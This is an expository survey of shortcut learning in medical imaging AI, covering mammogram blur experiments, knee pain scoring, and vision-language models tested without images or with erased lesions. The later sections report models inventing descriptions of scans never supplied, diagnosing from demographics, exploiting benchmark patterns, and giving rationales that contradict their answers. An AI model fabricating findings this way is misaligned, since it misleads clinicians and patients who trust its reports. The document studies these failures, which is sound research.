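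The test set had four groups of 25 patients, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The ordinary classifier was right for only 33.3 percent of patients in its worst group. Training on data in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated raised this to 56.0 percent, and several versions of the penalty based on the agents' choices did at least as well. The improvement is evidence that the classifier relied on the selected features, because discouraging their use changed its performance where the drain and the diagnosis conflicted. This evidence applies only to the features as a group, since nobody tested whether the heart-monitor leads or the printed text had any effect of their own.

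The search also relied more on human labels than the agents' instructions suggest. The 600 images used to find the directions were evenly divided by drain and diagnosis, and the researchers chose the settings by checking performance on groups defined by drains. A hospital that did not know about the drain shortcut could not have done either. With 25 patients per group, one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points, so a small lead over balanced training means little. The team did not compare the classifier with radiologists, and the classifier's score of 56 percent in the worst group is barely better than chance.

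## Comparing radiologists with networks, and useful signals experts do not grade

A model may depend on a cue that the physicians auditing it do not recognize, such as a faint texture in the tissue. The texture could be scanner noise or an effect of disease that no textbook describes. To tell which, researchers first need to know where the model's route differs from the expert's. One way to find out is to have people and networks read the same altered images.

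### Blurring mammograms for radiologists and networks

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ran such an experiment on screening mammograms. They removed fine detail with a filter that splits an image into wave patterns of different widths and weakens the narrow ones. A reader who depends on fine detail should do worse without it. Each filter was set to a width between 0.17 and 4 millimeters, measured on the breast itself. Patterns of that width kept 61 percent of their strength, and narrower ones kept less. Including the unaltered images, there were nine levels of blur. The researchers preferred blur to a more realistic change, such as using images from a new hospital, because they knew exactly what information blur removed.

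Ten radiologists read 720 exams and judged whether each of the 1,440 breasts contained a cancer; 62 did. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because seeing another version could have influenced the answer. A trained network keeps no memory of earlier images, so five networks read every exam at all nine levels of blur. All five used a design that scans the whole mammogram and then zooms in on suspicious patches. A second design, which examines several views together, led to the same conclusions.

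The team analyzed microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions separately. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that radiologists often have to enlarge to see clearly. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions of the breast's structure, are larger and have less distinct edges.

Each radiologist had covered only one in nine combinations of exam and blur. A raw comparison could therefore have mistaken a difficult batch of exams, or a cautious reader, for an effect of blur. To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which the log odds of a "cancer" answer are the sum of four parts:

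log odds = lesion type + exam + blur + reader

The first part is the general tendency to call that type of lesion cancer. The second accounts for exams that look more or less suspicious than others of their type. The third is the effect of each level of blur on each type of lesion, and the fourth accounts for the habits of the individual radiologist or network. If the blur effect were −1, for instance, blur would multiply the odds by 0.37 and lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.27.

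The blur effect shows whether readers became less inclined to report cancer, but not whether they became less accurate. To assess accuracy, the researchers used the fitted model to fill in the missing answers, then measured how well the predictions separated malignant cases from others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic they used is the largest gap between hit rate and false alarm rate at any threshold, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The filled-in answers depend on the assumption that blur affects all exams with the same type of lesion equally.

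For microcalcifications, blur made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate. The radiologists' accuracy fell at milder levels of blur and then leveled off, while the networks' accuracy fell only at the strongest levels. Since both needed fine detail, the researchers could not conclude that radiologists and networks used different features.

For soft tissue lesions, blur impaired the networks but had almost no effect on the radiologists, although most blur levels were strong enough for a radiologist to notice. The networks therefore relied on detail that the radiologists did not need.

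Makino and colleagues did not score the radiologists against the networks, because the two groups had worked under different conditions. They compared each group only with its own performance on sharp images. The paper cites earlier work on both network designs as evidence of human-level performance, but clinician-level accuracy is an assumption here.

The contrast disappeared when the researchers combined the two kinds of lesion. To see how this can happen, suppose blur lowers radiologists' detection rate by 30 percentage points for microcalcifications and not at all for soft tissue lesions, while it lowers a network's rate by 15 points for each. If the two kinds are equally common, both lose 15 points on average and appear to respond to blur in the same way. The real groups were similar in size, with 26 malignant microcalcifications and 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. Both groups were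 small, and the researchers reached 30 only by combining several types of soft tissue lesion.

### Where the extra detail was

The team next asked seven radiologists to read 120 of the exams without blur and draw up to three boxes around the most suspicious parts of each image they considered malignant. The team then blurred the area inside the boxes, the area outside them, or the whole image, and ran the networks again.

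For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the radiologists' boxes reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the inside reduced it less. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore in parts of the breast that the radiologists had not marked. For microcalcifications, the networks also used some detail outside the boxes, though mild blur inside them reduced performance about as much as mild blur everywhere. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of detail outside the boxes, because the boxes were small and blurring the rest changed far more of the image.

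The networks might also have done worse because they had not been trained on blurred images. To test this, Makino and colleagues trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. These networks still lost accuracy on microcalcifications, so the blur had removed information they needed. On soft tissue lesions, they separated malignant from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The coarser signs left in the blurred images were enough for these lesions, but networks trained on sharp images still relied on fine detail.

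The study did not establish what that detail was. Fine patterns spread across a mammogram could come from the detector or the image processing, like the device signatures that Bender and colleagues found in photoacoustic images, and would then be a shortcut. They could also come from breast tissue that differs in women with cancer. Networks could manage without the detail, but that doesn't show it was a shortcut, because a real sign can be redundant when other signs are present. All the images came from a single health system, and the researchers did not test whether the same detail predicts cancer elsewhere.

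### What radiologists detect in half a second

Radiologists also respond to something in mammograms that they cannot point to. Psychologists study this by flashing an image too briefly for a deliberate search. They often report the results as *d′*, which compares the hit rate with the false alarm rate after converting each to a position on the bell curve:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

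A *d′* of 0 means performance at chance. If the ratings of healthy and diseased cases follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A *d′* of 1 then corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments in which 49 breast radiologists viewed mammograms for half a second each. They rated how abnormal each image was and, when it showed a whole breast, clicked on the most likely place for a lesion. The cancers were subtle masses and distortions, with no bright specks of calcium. The radiologists distinguished abnormal from normal images with a *d′* of about 1, but they could not locate the lesions. In the condition where they did best, 21 percent of their clicks landed in the right region, which on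 average covered 18 percent of the breast.

The radiologists even did better than chance when the image showed only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They also did better than chance with lesion-free patches of tissue about an eighth the size of a breast, where *d′* was 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches provided independent evidence, their combined *d′* would be √8 times as large, or 0.9 to 1.1, enough to account for the result with whole breasts. Evans and colleagues concluded that the signal is spread through the breast tissue. The radiologists' ratings showed no relation to breast density (the share of dense tissue), a known risk factor.

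The signal was mostly in the fine detail. *d′* was 1.06 with the complete images and 0.26 with only the coarse structure. With only the fine detail, *d′* did not differ significantly from its value with the complete images.

This signal resembles the one the networks used in the blur experiment, since both consist of fine detail and lie partly outside the lesion. But blur hardly affected the radiologists in that experiment when they looked for soft tissue lesions, probably because they could examine the images at length and find the lesion itself. The two studies also measured fine detail differently, one by its size on the screen and the other by its size on the breast. These studies do not establish that the networks and the radiologists detected the same thing.

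The signal can precede a visible cancer. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 readers 200 mammograms of single breasts for half a second each. There were 40 normal images and 40 of each kind in this table:

| Images compared with normal mammograms | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Cancer visible | 0.813 |
| Healthy breast, cancer in the other one | 0.648 |
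| Two years before diagnosis, signs visible in hindsight | 0.642 |
| Two years before diagnosis, no visible signs | 0.555 |

The last figure is barely above chance, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, which would be very unlikely if they had been guessing. Breast density was similar in all the groups, but there are other possible confounders. Age affects both breast tissue and the risk of cancer, so radiologists may have been responding partly to signs of age.

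Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tried to strengthen the signal by removing coarse patterns and brightening what was left. Thirty-four radiologists rated 120 mammograms from half-second views, once unaltered and once with each of two filters. The pattern widths below are widths on the screen, calculated from the filter settings and the viewing distance.

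| Patterns removed | Radiologists | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0.645 |
| Wider than 2 cm | 21 | 0.657 |
| Wider than 1 cm | 15 | 0.557 |
| Wider than 0.7 cm | 13 | 0.611 |
| Wider than 0.5 cm | 19 | 0.562 |

On images taken up to three years before any visible cancer, the 2 cm filter raised the AUC by 0.134 and the 0.7 cm filter raised it by 0.110. The 2 cm filter did not reduce performance on visible cancers, and the researchers suggest using it to identify women at higher risk.

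However, the radiologists did better with the 0.7 cm filter than with the 1 cm filter, even though it removes everything the 1 cm filter does and more. Raat and Evans propose that patterns between 0.7 and 1 cm wide contain noise that hides the signal. Chance seems at least as likely, because each filter had a different group of radiologists and only 20 of the images were taken before a cancer was visible.

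First impressions are also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart. Only 13 readers reached 0.6, the usual minimum for research, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with their own earlier ratings. Agreement between different readers was 0.31.

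Radiologists may make little use of these impressions in normal reading. In an earlier study by the same group, *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021), 19 radiologists rated 60 cases both at a glimpse and under ordinary conditions. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 for the cancers. It was 0.24 for the normal cases, so a bad first impression may contribute to some false alarms. In the terms used for networks, radiologists seem to encode the signal but rely on it only weakly.

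The same paper reports that the signal could add to what a network detects. On 80 cases, a deep learning tool had an AUC of 0.79, which rose to 0.88 when the researchers combined its score with the average glimpse rating of 53 radiologists. Both figures are uncertain because only 20 of the cases were cancers, and no clinic could have 53 radiologists rate every case. When the researchers added one radiologist's ratings at a time, the average improvement was about 3 percent.

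People can learn part of the skill of sensing abnormality in a mammogram much as a network does, from labeled examples. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) showed mammograms to 15 people with no medical background and told them only which category each image belonged to. After nine sessions, 12 of them had improved on every category, including images with no visible lesion. Expert perception evidently includes patterns that experts have never named, so the lack of a name is weak evidence that a network's cue is a shortcut.

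### A knee score trained on patients' pain

Knee X-rays provide a more detailed test of whether networks can find useful signs that experts do not grade. Doctors grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses.

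In 2021, researchers reported training a network to predict, from an X-ray alone, how much pain a patient felt in a knee. The data came from 4,172 people at five US sites who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained and tuned the network on 25,049 observations, each of one knee at one visit, and tested it on 11,320 observations from other patients. During training, they also penalized it for errors in predicting the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other findings that radiologists record, to guide it toward medically meaningful features.

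The network's score explained 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the radiologists' grade. Neither is high, since pain depends on much more than the state of the joint. The difference was larger for the racial gap in pain, which the researchers measured on a 100-point scale:

| Adjustment | Remaining gap between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
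|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (95% CI 3 to 16) |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% (95% CI 33 to 56) |

The score also explained more of the gaps by income (32 percent, against 16 percent for radiologists' grades) and education (30 percent against 8). The study compared the score directly with those grades, but it did not test whether the score matched clinicians' accuracy, because the radiologists had been grading arthritis rather than predicting pain.

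Race is the most worrying possible shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognize a patient's race on several kinds of scan, and in these data race predicts pain. The researchers estimated the remaining gap with a regression that included both race and the score, which works out as

remaining gap = total gap − *b* × (difference between the groups' average scores)

Here *b* measures how strongly the score predicts pain among patients of the same group. If the score reflected only race, *b* would be zero and the gap would not shrink. But the score predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among the others, so it reflected more than race.

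The score could still mislead if it reflected both real damage and some information about race. The damage would make *b* positive, and the information about race would widen the difference between the average scores. The score would then seem to explain more of the gap than the damage really did.

Another experiment helps with this problem, although the researchers ran it to study the value of diverse data. They trained a network on X-rays from non-Black patients only. It had little opportunity to learn that Black patients reported more pain, yet its predictions accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. The predictions of networks trained on equally large mixed groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to diversity, since a network can't learn signs that are rare in its training data, but a race shortcut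 would produce the same difference. The figure of about a fifth is therefore fairly safe from this objection, but the full 43 percent is less certain.

Other checks make a hospital shortcut unlikely. When the researchers tested the model on each of the five sites after training it on the other four, its score explained on average 13 percent of the variation in pain and 31 percent of the racial gap, compared with 10 and 7 percent for the grade. The score also still predicted pain after they adjusted for recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index and previous knee injury or surgery. But all five sites belonged to one study and took their X-rays in the same standard position, so testing on a held-out site was a weaker check than using images from unrelated hospitals.

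The score also contained information beyond the known findings. The grade and the 18 other findings together accounted for 73 percent of its variation, and adjusting for them did not weaken its link with pain. The researchers could not determine what the remaining information was. Their heat maps highlighted the joint and its surroundings, so stray marks on the film are an unlikely source, but the maps did not identify a specific feature.

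MRI results were available for about a fifth of the observations. Among these, the network's score explained 52 percent of the racial gap, and a summary of the MRI findings explained 2 percent. The network may detect damage that even MRI readings miss. But the result also calls for caution, because MRI shows cartilage and bone marrow much better than X-rays do, so serious damage should appear on it. However, the summary was crude, with only ten yes-or-no findings.

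A model limited to the findings that radiologists already grade would have missed this extra information, whatever it was. That could affect who is offered a knee replacement, because surgeons consider the X-ray when they decide. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers call this analysis speculative, and only a trial could show whether those patients would benefit.

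### Telling a new sign from a shortcut

A signal that experts do not recognize deserves more trust if it still predicts the disease at unrelated hospitals and has a plausible biological cause. Neither condition is enough alone, because some shortcuts, such as chest drains, also work at other hospitals, and a biological explanation is easy to invent once a result is known.

Research on bowel cancer shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, researchers grouped the tissue patches that a network had scored and found that the highest-risk group showed tumor cells beside fat. They suggested several possible reasons, including obesity, inflammatory bowel disease, fat cells that help the cancer, and a tumor that grows into its surroundings with an irregular edge. With so many possible reasons, the biology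 alone could not have ruled out a confounder.

Evidence from other patients and from pathologists strengthened the case. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that machine-learned tissue features were associated with spread to the lymph nodes in an external test, even after adjustment for known clinical variables. According to the meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, separate deep learning studies linked contact between tumor and fat to worse outcomes in patients from multiple centers, and more extensive contact carried a higher risk. The network's feature overlapped substantially with one that pathologists had observed themselves, and trained pathologists can now look for it on routine slides. All the studies in the meta-analysis were retrospective, so differences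 in treatment may explain part of the association.

The knee score passed a test across sites in one study, but the anatomical source of its extra information is unknown. The evidence for the mammogram detail is weaker still, because Makino and colleagues tested it at one institution and did not isolate a feature that a pathologist could look for in the tissue.

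## Vision-language models that answer without the image

The networks discussed so far received only an image, so any shortcut they used had to be in that image. A vision-language model also receives a question, which may reveal the answer, as when "Where is the pneumothorax?" implies that there is one.

In a typical design, an image encoder converts the scan into numbers, and a language model uses them and the question to generate an answer. This design doesn't force the answer to depend on the scan. The model can instead rely on the question's wording, on how common a disease is in patients of a certain age, or on patterns in the benchmark, the standard set of questions that developers use to compare models. For instance, if most of the questions about whether a scan shows edema are paired with scans that do, "yes" will usually be correct.

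### Correct answers with flawed descriptions

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They gave it 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz for medical professionals, and it answered 81.6 percent correctly. Nine physicians, each answering the questions in their own specialty, scored 77.8 percent from memory and 95.2 percent when they could look things up. GPT-4V therefore matched physicians only when they had no reference material, and only one physician answered each question.

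GPT-4V was prompted to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason toward an answer. The physicians checked each part against the journal's official explanation. Of the 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5 percent) had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2 percent of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 percent. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause.

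These figures don't show that GPT-4V ignored the images. A model might use a photograph and still describe it badly, and the team did not test GPT-4V without the photographs. The grading was also somewhat subjective. When a second physician regraded 34 cases, the kappa for agreement on the image descriptions was only 0.47. The team did not grade the physicians' reasoning, so there is no human figure to compare with the 35.5 percent.

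### Benchmark scores without images

Removing the image is a more direct test. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reported that leading models of the GPT-5 generation often guessed correctly without it. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues measured the effect more closely in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three developers have since released newer models.

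The researchers ran six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They did not tell the models when images were missing. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy.

This ratio counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. A model that scores 80 percent on yes-or-no questions with the images, and guesses at random without them, keeps 63 percent of its accuracy. The paper's counts allow a stricter calculation for two of the medical benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Both offer options A to E, so random guessing should score about 20 percent. GPT-5.1 scored about 44 percent on each without images, compared with 61.5 and 65.5 percent with them. With 20 points subtracted from every score, GPT-5.1 kept 57 and 52 percent of its accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro kept only 25 and 31 percent. Both models did better than chance without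 the images, but the average does not show the large difference between them.

The models rarely pointed out that images were missing. Asadi and colleagues call a response a "mirage" if it describes an image nobody supplied, without expressing doubt. On a separate set of 200 questions sent without images, the models they tested produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report stating that the lungs were clear and the heart was normal in size.

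To test how much the patterns in a benchmark can reveal about its answers, the team trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test, this small model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, even though it could not take images as input. It had trained on questions from the same benchmark, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked, and its score does not show how it would perform in a clinic.

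Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. When they did this with three models, only 23 to 26 percent of the questions remained. Chance explains part of the loss, since if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49 percent of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, below the score expected from random guessing. That makes sense if GPT-5.1 often repeated the answer it had given without the image, because the cleaning kept only the questions on which that answer was wrong.

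### Answering as if the image were there

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks, and it was less accurate on all three when told that the image was missing. In one condition, they used the ordinary prompt, which asks for an answer based on the provided image, but left the image out. In the other, they added a sentence telling the model that the image was missing and asking for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, GPT-5.1 did better under the ordinary prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

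The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. When it treats the task as guessing, it answers cautiously from what the question reveals. When it responds as though an image were present, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. In support of this, Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark, as if it had learned the benchmark's patterns or seen some of its questions in training. But the researchers compared the two conditions in only one model, and the sentence added to the prompt may have changed that model's behavior in other ways, for example by making it more hesitant.

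Whatever the cause, the difference matters for building benchmarks. Developers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess the answers without it. If models do better when they aren't told to guess, this check will miss some of those questions.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, and let *H* be the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once a model has the information after the bar. The best model that uses the image can bring its loss down to *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), and the best model that ignores the image can reach *H*(*A* | *Q*). The penalty for ignoring the image is therefore

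*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, so that the second term is zero. If the wording makes both answers equally likely, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss per question. If the wording makes one answer 95 percent likely, the increase is only −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.20. The pressure on a model to use the scan therefore falls as the wording better predicts the answer.

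Ahmed and colleagues add that training data contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to refuse them. They tested this by adding blank and wrong images to the training data and making refusal the correct response. Across 15 training runs with ten models, mirage rates on such images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. General refusal training did not have this effect. The images ranged from chest X-rays to documents. But the models also refused some questions with valid images, between 3.5 and 25 percent in four runs of one model.

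### Diagnoses from age, sex and race

A model that receives no scan can still base its diagnosis on how common a disease is. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one image was attached, but attached none, and asked for a diagnosis. The prompts named the type of image, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra sent each prompt 100 times.

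When the prompt mentioned a skin mole but didn't describe the patient, Claude always declined to diagnose. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type. For chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 responses. Claude named sarcoidosis less often, and one of its diagnoses was "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". Gemini almost always declined to diagnose.

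Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, so Vohra's experiment can't distinguish a reasonable use of these facts from bias. The behavior was also erratic. Claude declined all 100 times when Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole".

These experiments don't show how models answer when they have a scan. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer given with an image was based on it. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) found a hint that text cues also matter when the image is present. For each question in a radiology benchmark, they measured how much the wording raised the probability that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, gave to the right answer without the image. This measure predicted, with an AUC of 0.677, which questions MedGemma would answer correctly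 and confidently with the image. This is only a correlation, and some questions may be easy both with and without the image.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Researchers can test how a model uses a scan by keeping the question and replacing the scan with one that calls for a different answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, June 2026) applies this test to eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five take an image and a question. Two are text-only controls that received just the question. The eighth, which received just the image, is a set of simple classifiers, one per finding, built on the features of RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray model that Fel and colleagues also used.

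The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources. In 452 questions, a radiologist had marked the finding on the X-ray, so the correct answer was always yes. Another 1,400 also asked whether a finding was present, with 650 correct answers of yes and 750 of no. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray accurately.

For the questions about findings, the researchers replaced each X-ray twice with one from another patient. The same-label swap used an X-ray with the same correct answer, and the opposite-label swap used one with the opposite answer. They then looked at the questions a system had originally answered correctly and calculated three measures:

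- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage of these answers that changed under the opposite-label swap. A perfect reader would score 100.
- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage that stayed the same under the same-label swap. A perfect reader would score 100 here too.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change, OFR − (100 − UAR).

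RAD-DINO changed 59.5 percent of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap, so its OFR was 59.5. It kept 82.3 percent under the same-label swap and changed the other 17.7 percent, so its SSP was 59.5 − 17.7 = 41.8 points.

The subtraction is necessary because a system might change its answers whenever the image changes, regardless of the finding. Such a system could have a high OFR, but its SSP would be near zero. A system that ignores the image never changes its answer under either swap, so its SSP is exactly zero. The SSP also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, because every answer that changes under the opposite-label swap is correct for the new X-ray, and so is every answer that stays the same under the other swap.

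| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Correct answers changed, same label | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2%* | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
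| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

*RAD-DINO answered only the 1,852 questions about findings. Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the subtraction because it covers only questions that Gemma answered in all three conditions.

The researchers sorted the systems into three groups, using a rule they had fixed before running the opposite-label swap. RAD-DINO, Gemma, MedGemma-1.5 and Qwen used the image, although they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. Mistral was unstable, changing its answers about equally often under both swaps. The third group ignored the image. It consisted of the text-only controls, which did so by design, and LLaVA-Med, a medical model that receives the image but answered yes to every question. All eight systems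 stayed in the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

A positive SSP doesn't prove that a system uses signs of disease. The replacement X-rays differed from the originals in many ways, so a system could have relied on a chest drain or the projection instead. When the researchers kept only the 680 questions for which all three X-rays had the same projection, the SSP of the image-using systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 instead of 22.7 to 41.8. Projection may account for some of the drop, though the smaller set could also have contained harder cases.

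### How a text-only model outscored models with images

MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3 percent without seeing an X-ray, more than either Mistral or LLaVA-Med, mainly because it answered yes to 92.6 percent of the questions about findings. On the questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8 percent, 4.5 points more than Gemma scored with the images, though always answering yes would have scored 100 percent. On the 1,400 questions where some answers were yes and others no, it scored 46.4 percent, while always answering no would have scored 53.6 percent.

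Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. On the 1,976 questions that require the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4 percent and the text-only model's was 53.0 percent. The images helped Gemma, but much less than one would expect from its ordinary accuracy.

Lotfinia and colleagues also repeated the simpler test of taking the image away. Their results call for caution in reading Asadi's figures, because a model can keep much of its score without images and still use them when it has them. Qwen kept 64.3 percent of its correct answers without any image, but changed 48.4 percent of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap. When the X-ray was replaced with a photograph of a cat or random noise, Gemma often declined to answer, usually with "I cannot answer this question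 because there is no chest". Every answer that Gemma, MedGemma-1.5 and Qwen did give to a question about a finding was "no", so their accuracy depended only on how many questions had "no" as the correct answer.

### Three radiologists on the same X-rays

Two radiologists answered the same questions as the systems about 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding. The radiologists scored 86.0 and 82.0 percent, while the systems scored between 50.0 and 73.0 percent. The systems that used the images raised false alarms on 40 to 49 percent of the X-rays without the finding. The radiologists had one advantage, since they viewed the images at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems received them at 224 by 224.

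On a balanced set, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is twice the accuracy minus 1. The radiologists' scores therefore correspond to SSPs of roughly 72 and 64, far above RAD-DINO's 41.8. These are only estimates, because the radiologists did not take the swap test.

A third radiologist joined the first two for a set of 80 X-rays that all showed the finding. The three radiologists scored 81.3, 73.8 and 58.8 percent, while LLaVA-Med scored 100 percent by answering yes every time. Anyone who saw only this comparison could have reported that a medical AI system outperformed three radiologists.

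The team also blacked out the region marked as showing the finding, much as other researchers had done with ordinary image classifiers. On the 100 positive X-rays in the balanced set, the three systems that used both the image and text changed 20.5 to 27.7 percent of their correct answers. One radiologist changed 38.4 percent and the other only 13.3 percent. Keeping an answer after the marked region is blacked out is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, especially since one of the radiologists judged only half of the marked regions accurate.

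### Newer models and erased lesions

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no commercial models. In November, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They used an AI tool to fill in the lesion with plausible tissue instead of replacing the whole image. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The images included colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and brain scans.

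The models answered 82.9 to 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when the lesion was present. After the researchers erased it, the models still reported the finding in 41.1 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) to 61.6 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 219 images. Neither a warning in the prompt nor the highest reasoning setting solved the problem in the three models the team examined further.

When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with a plain gray picture, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. The question alone therefore did not produce the answers about erased lesions. Something left in the picture must have contributed, such as the surrounding tissue, an instrument or traces of the lesion itself. The apparent progress since the models that Asadi and colleagues tested may be due to the different prompts. Gurram and colleagues allowed a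 model to ask for a better image, while the earlier multiple-choice prompts required an answer.

Incomplete erasure explains part of the result. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. In the 20 images they judged free of the finding, the nine models together reported it 43.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1). Some of these reports are probably ordinary false alarms, since the models also reported findings in 9.0 to 30.9 percent of unedited images without lesions. The specialists' task was to check the erasures, so it is still an assumption that these models are as accurate as clinicians.

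The team also tested pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without. Gemini 4 Argon found 68.0 percent of the polyps and did not report one in 78.6 percent of the polyp-free frames. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 64.1 and 68.0 percent. A model that ignored the image would give both frames the same answer, so its two percentages would add up to 100. The actual sums were about 147 and 132, so both models used the image, though they made many mistakes.

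### What a written rationale can show

Vision-language models can explain their answers in a radiologist's vocabulary without having used the evidence they mention. An explanation is more text from the same model, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. The clearest case is the text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on ReXVQA. It had never received the X-rays, yet it wrote explanations of them that were comparable to the benchmark's own and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

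An explanation can also contradict the answer it accompanies. In Vohra's experiment, 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma diagnoses came with reasoning that acknowledged the missing image. Hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would still have received a diagnosis of melanoma in these cases, although a person reading only the reasoning would have thought Claude had declined to diagnose.

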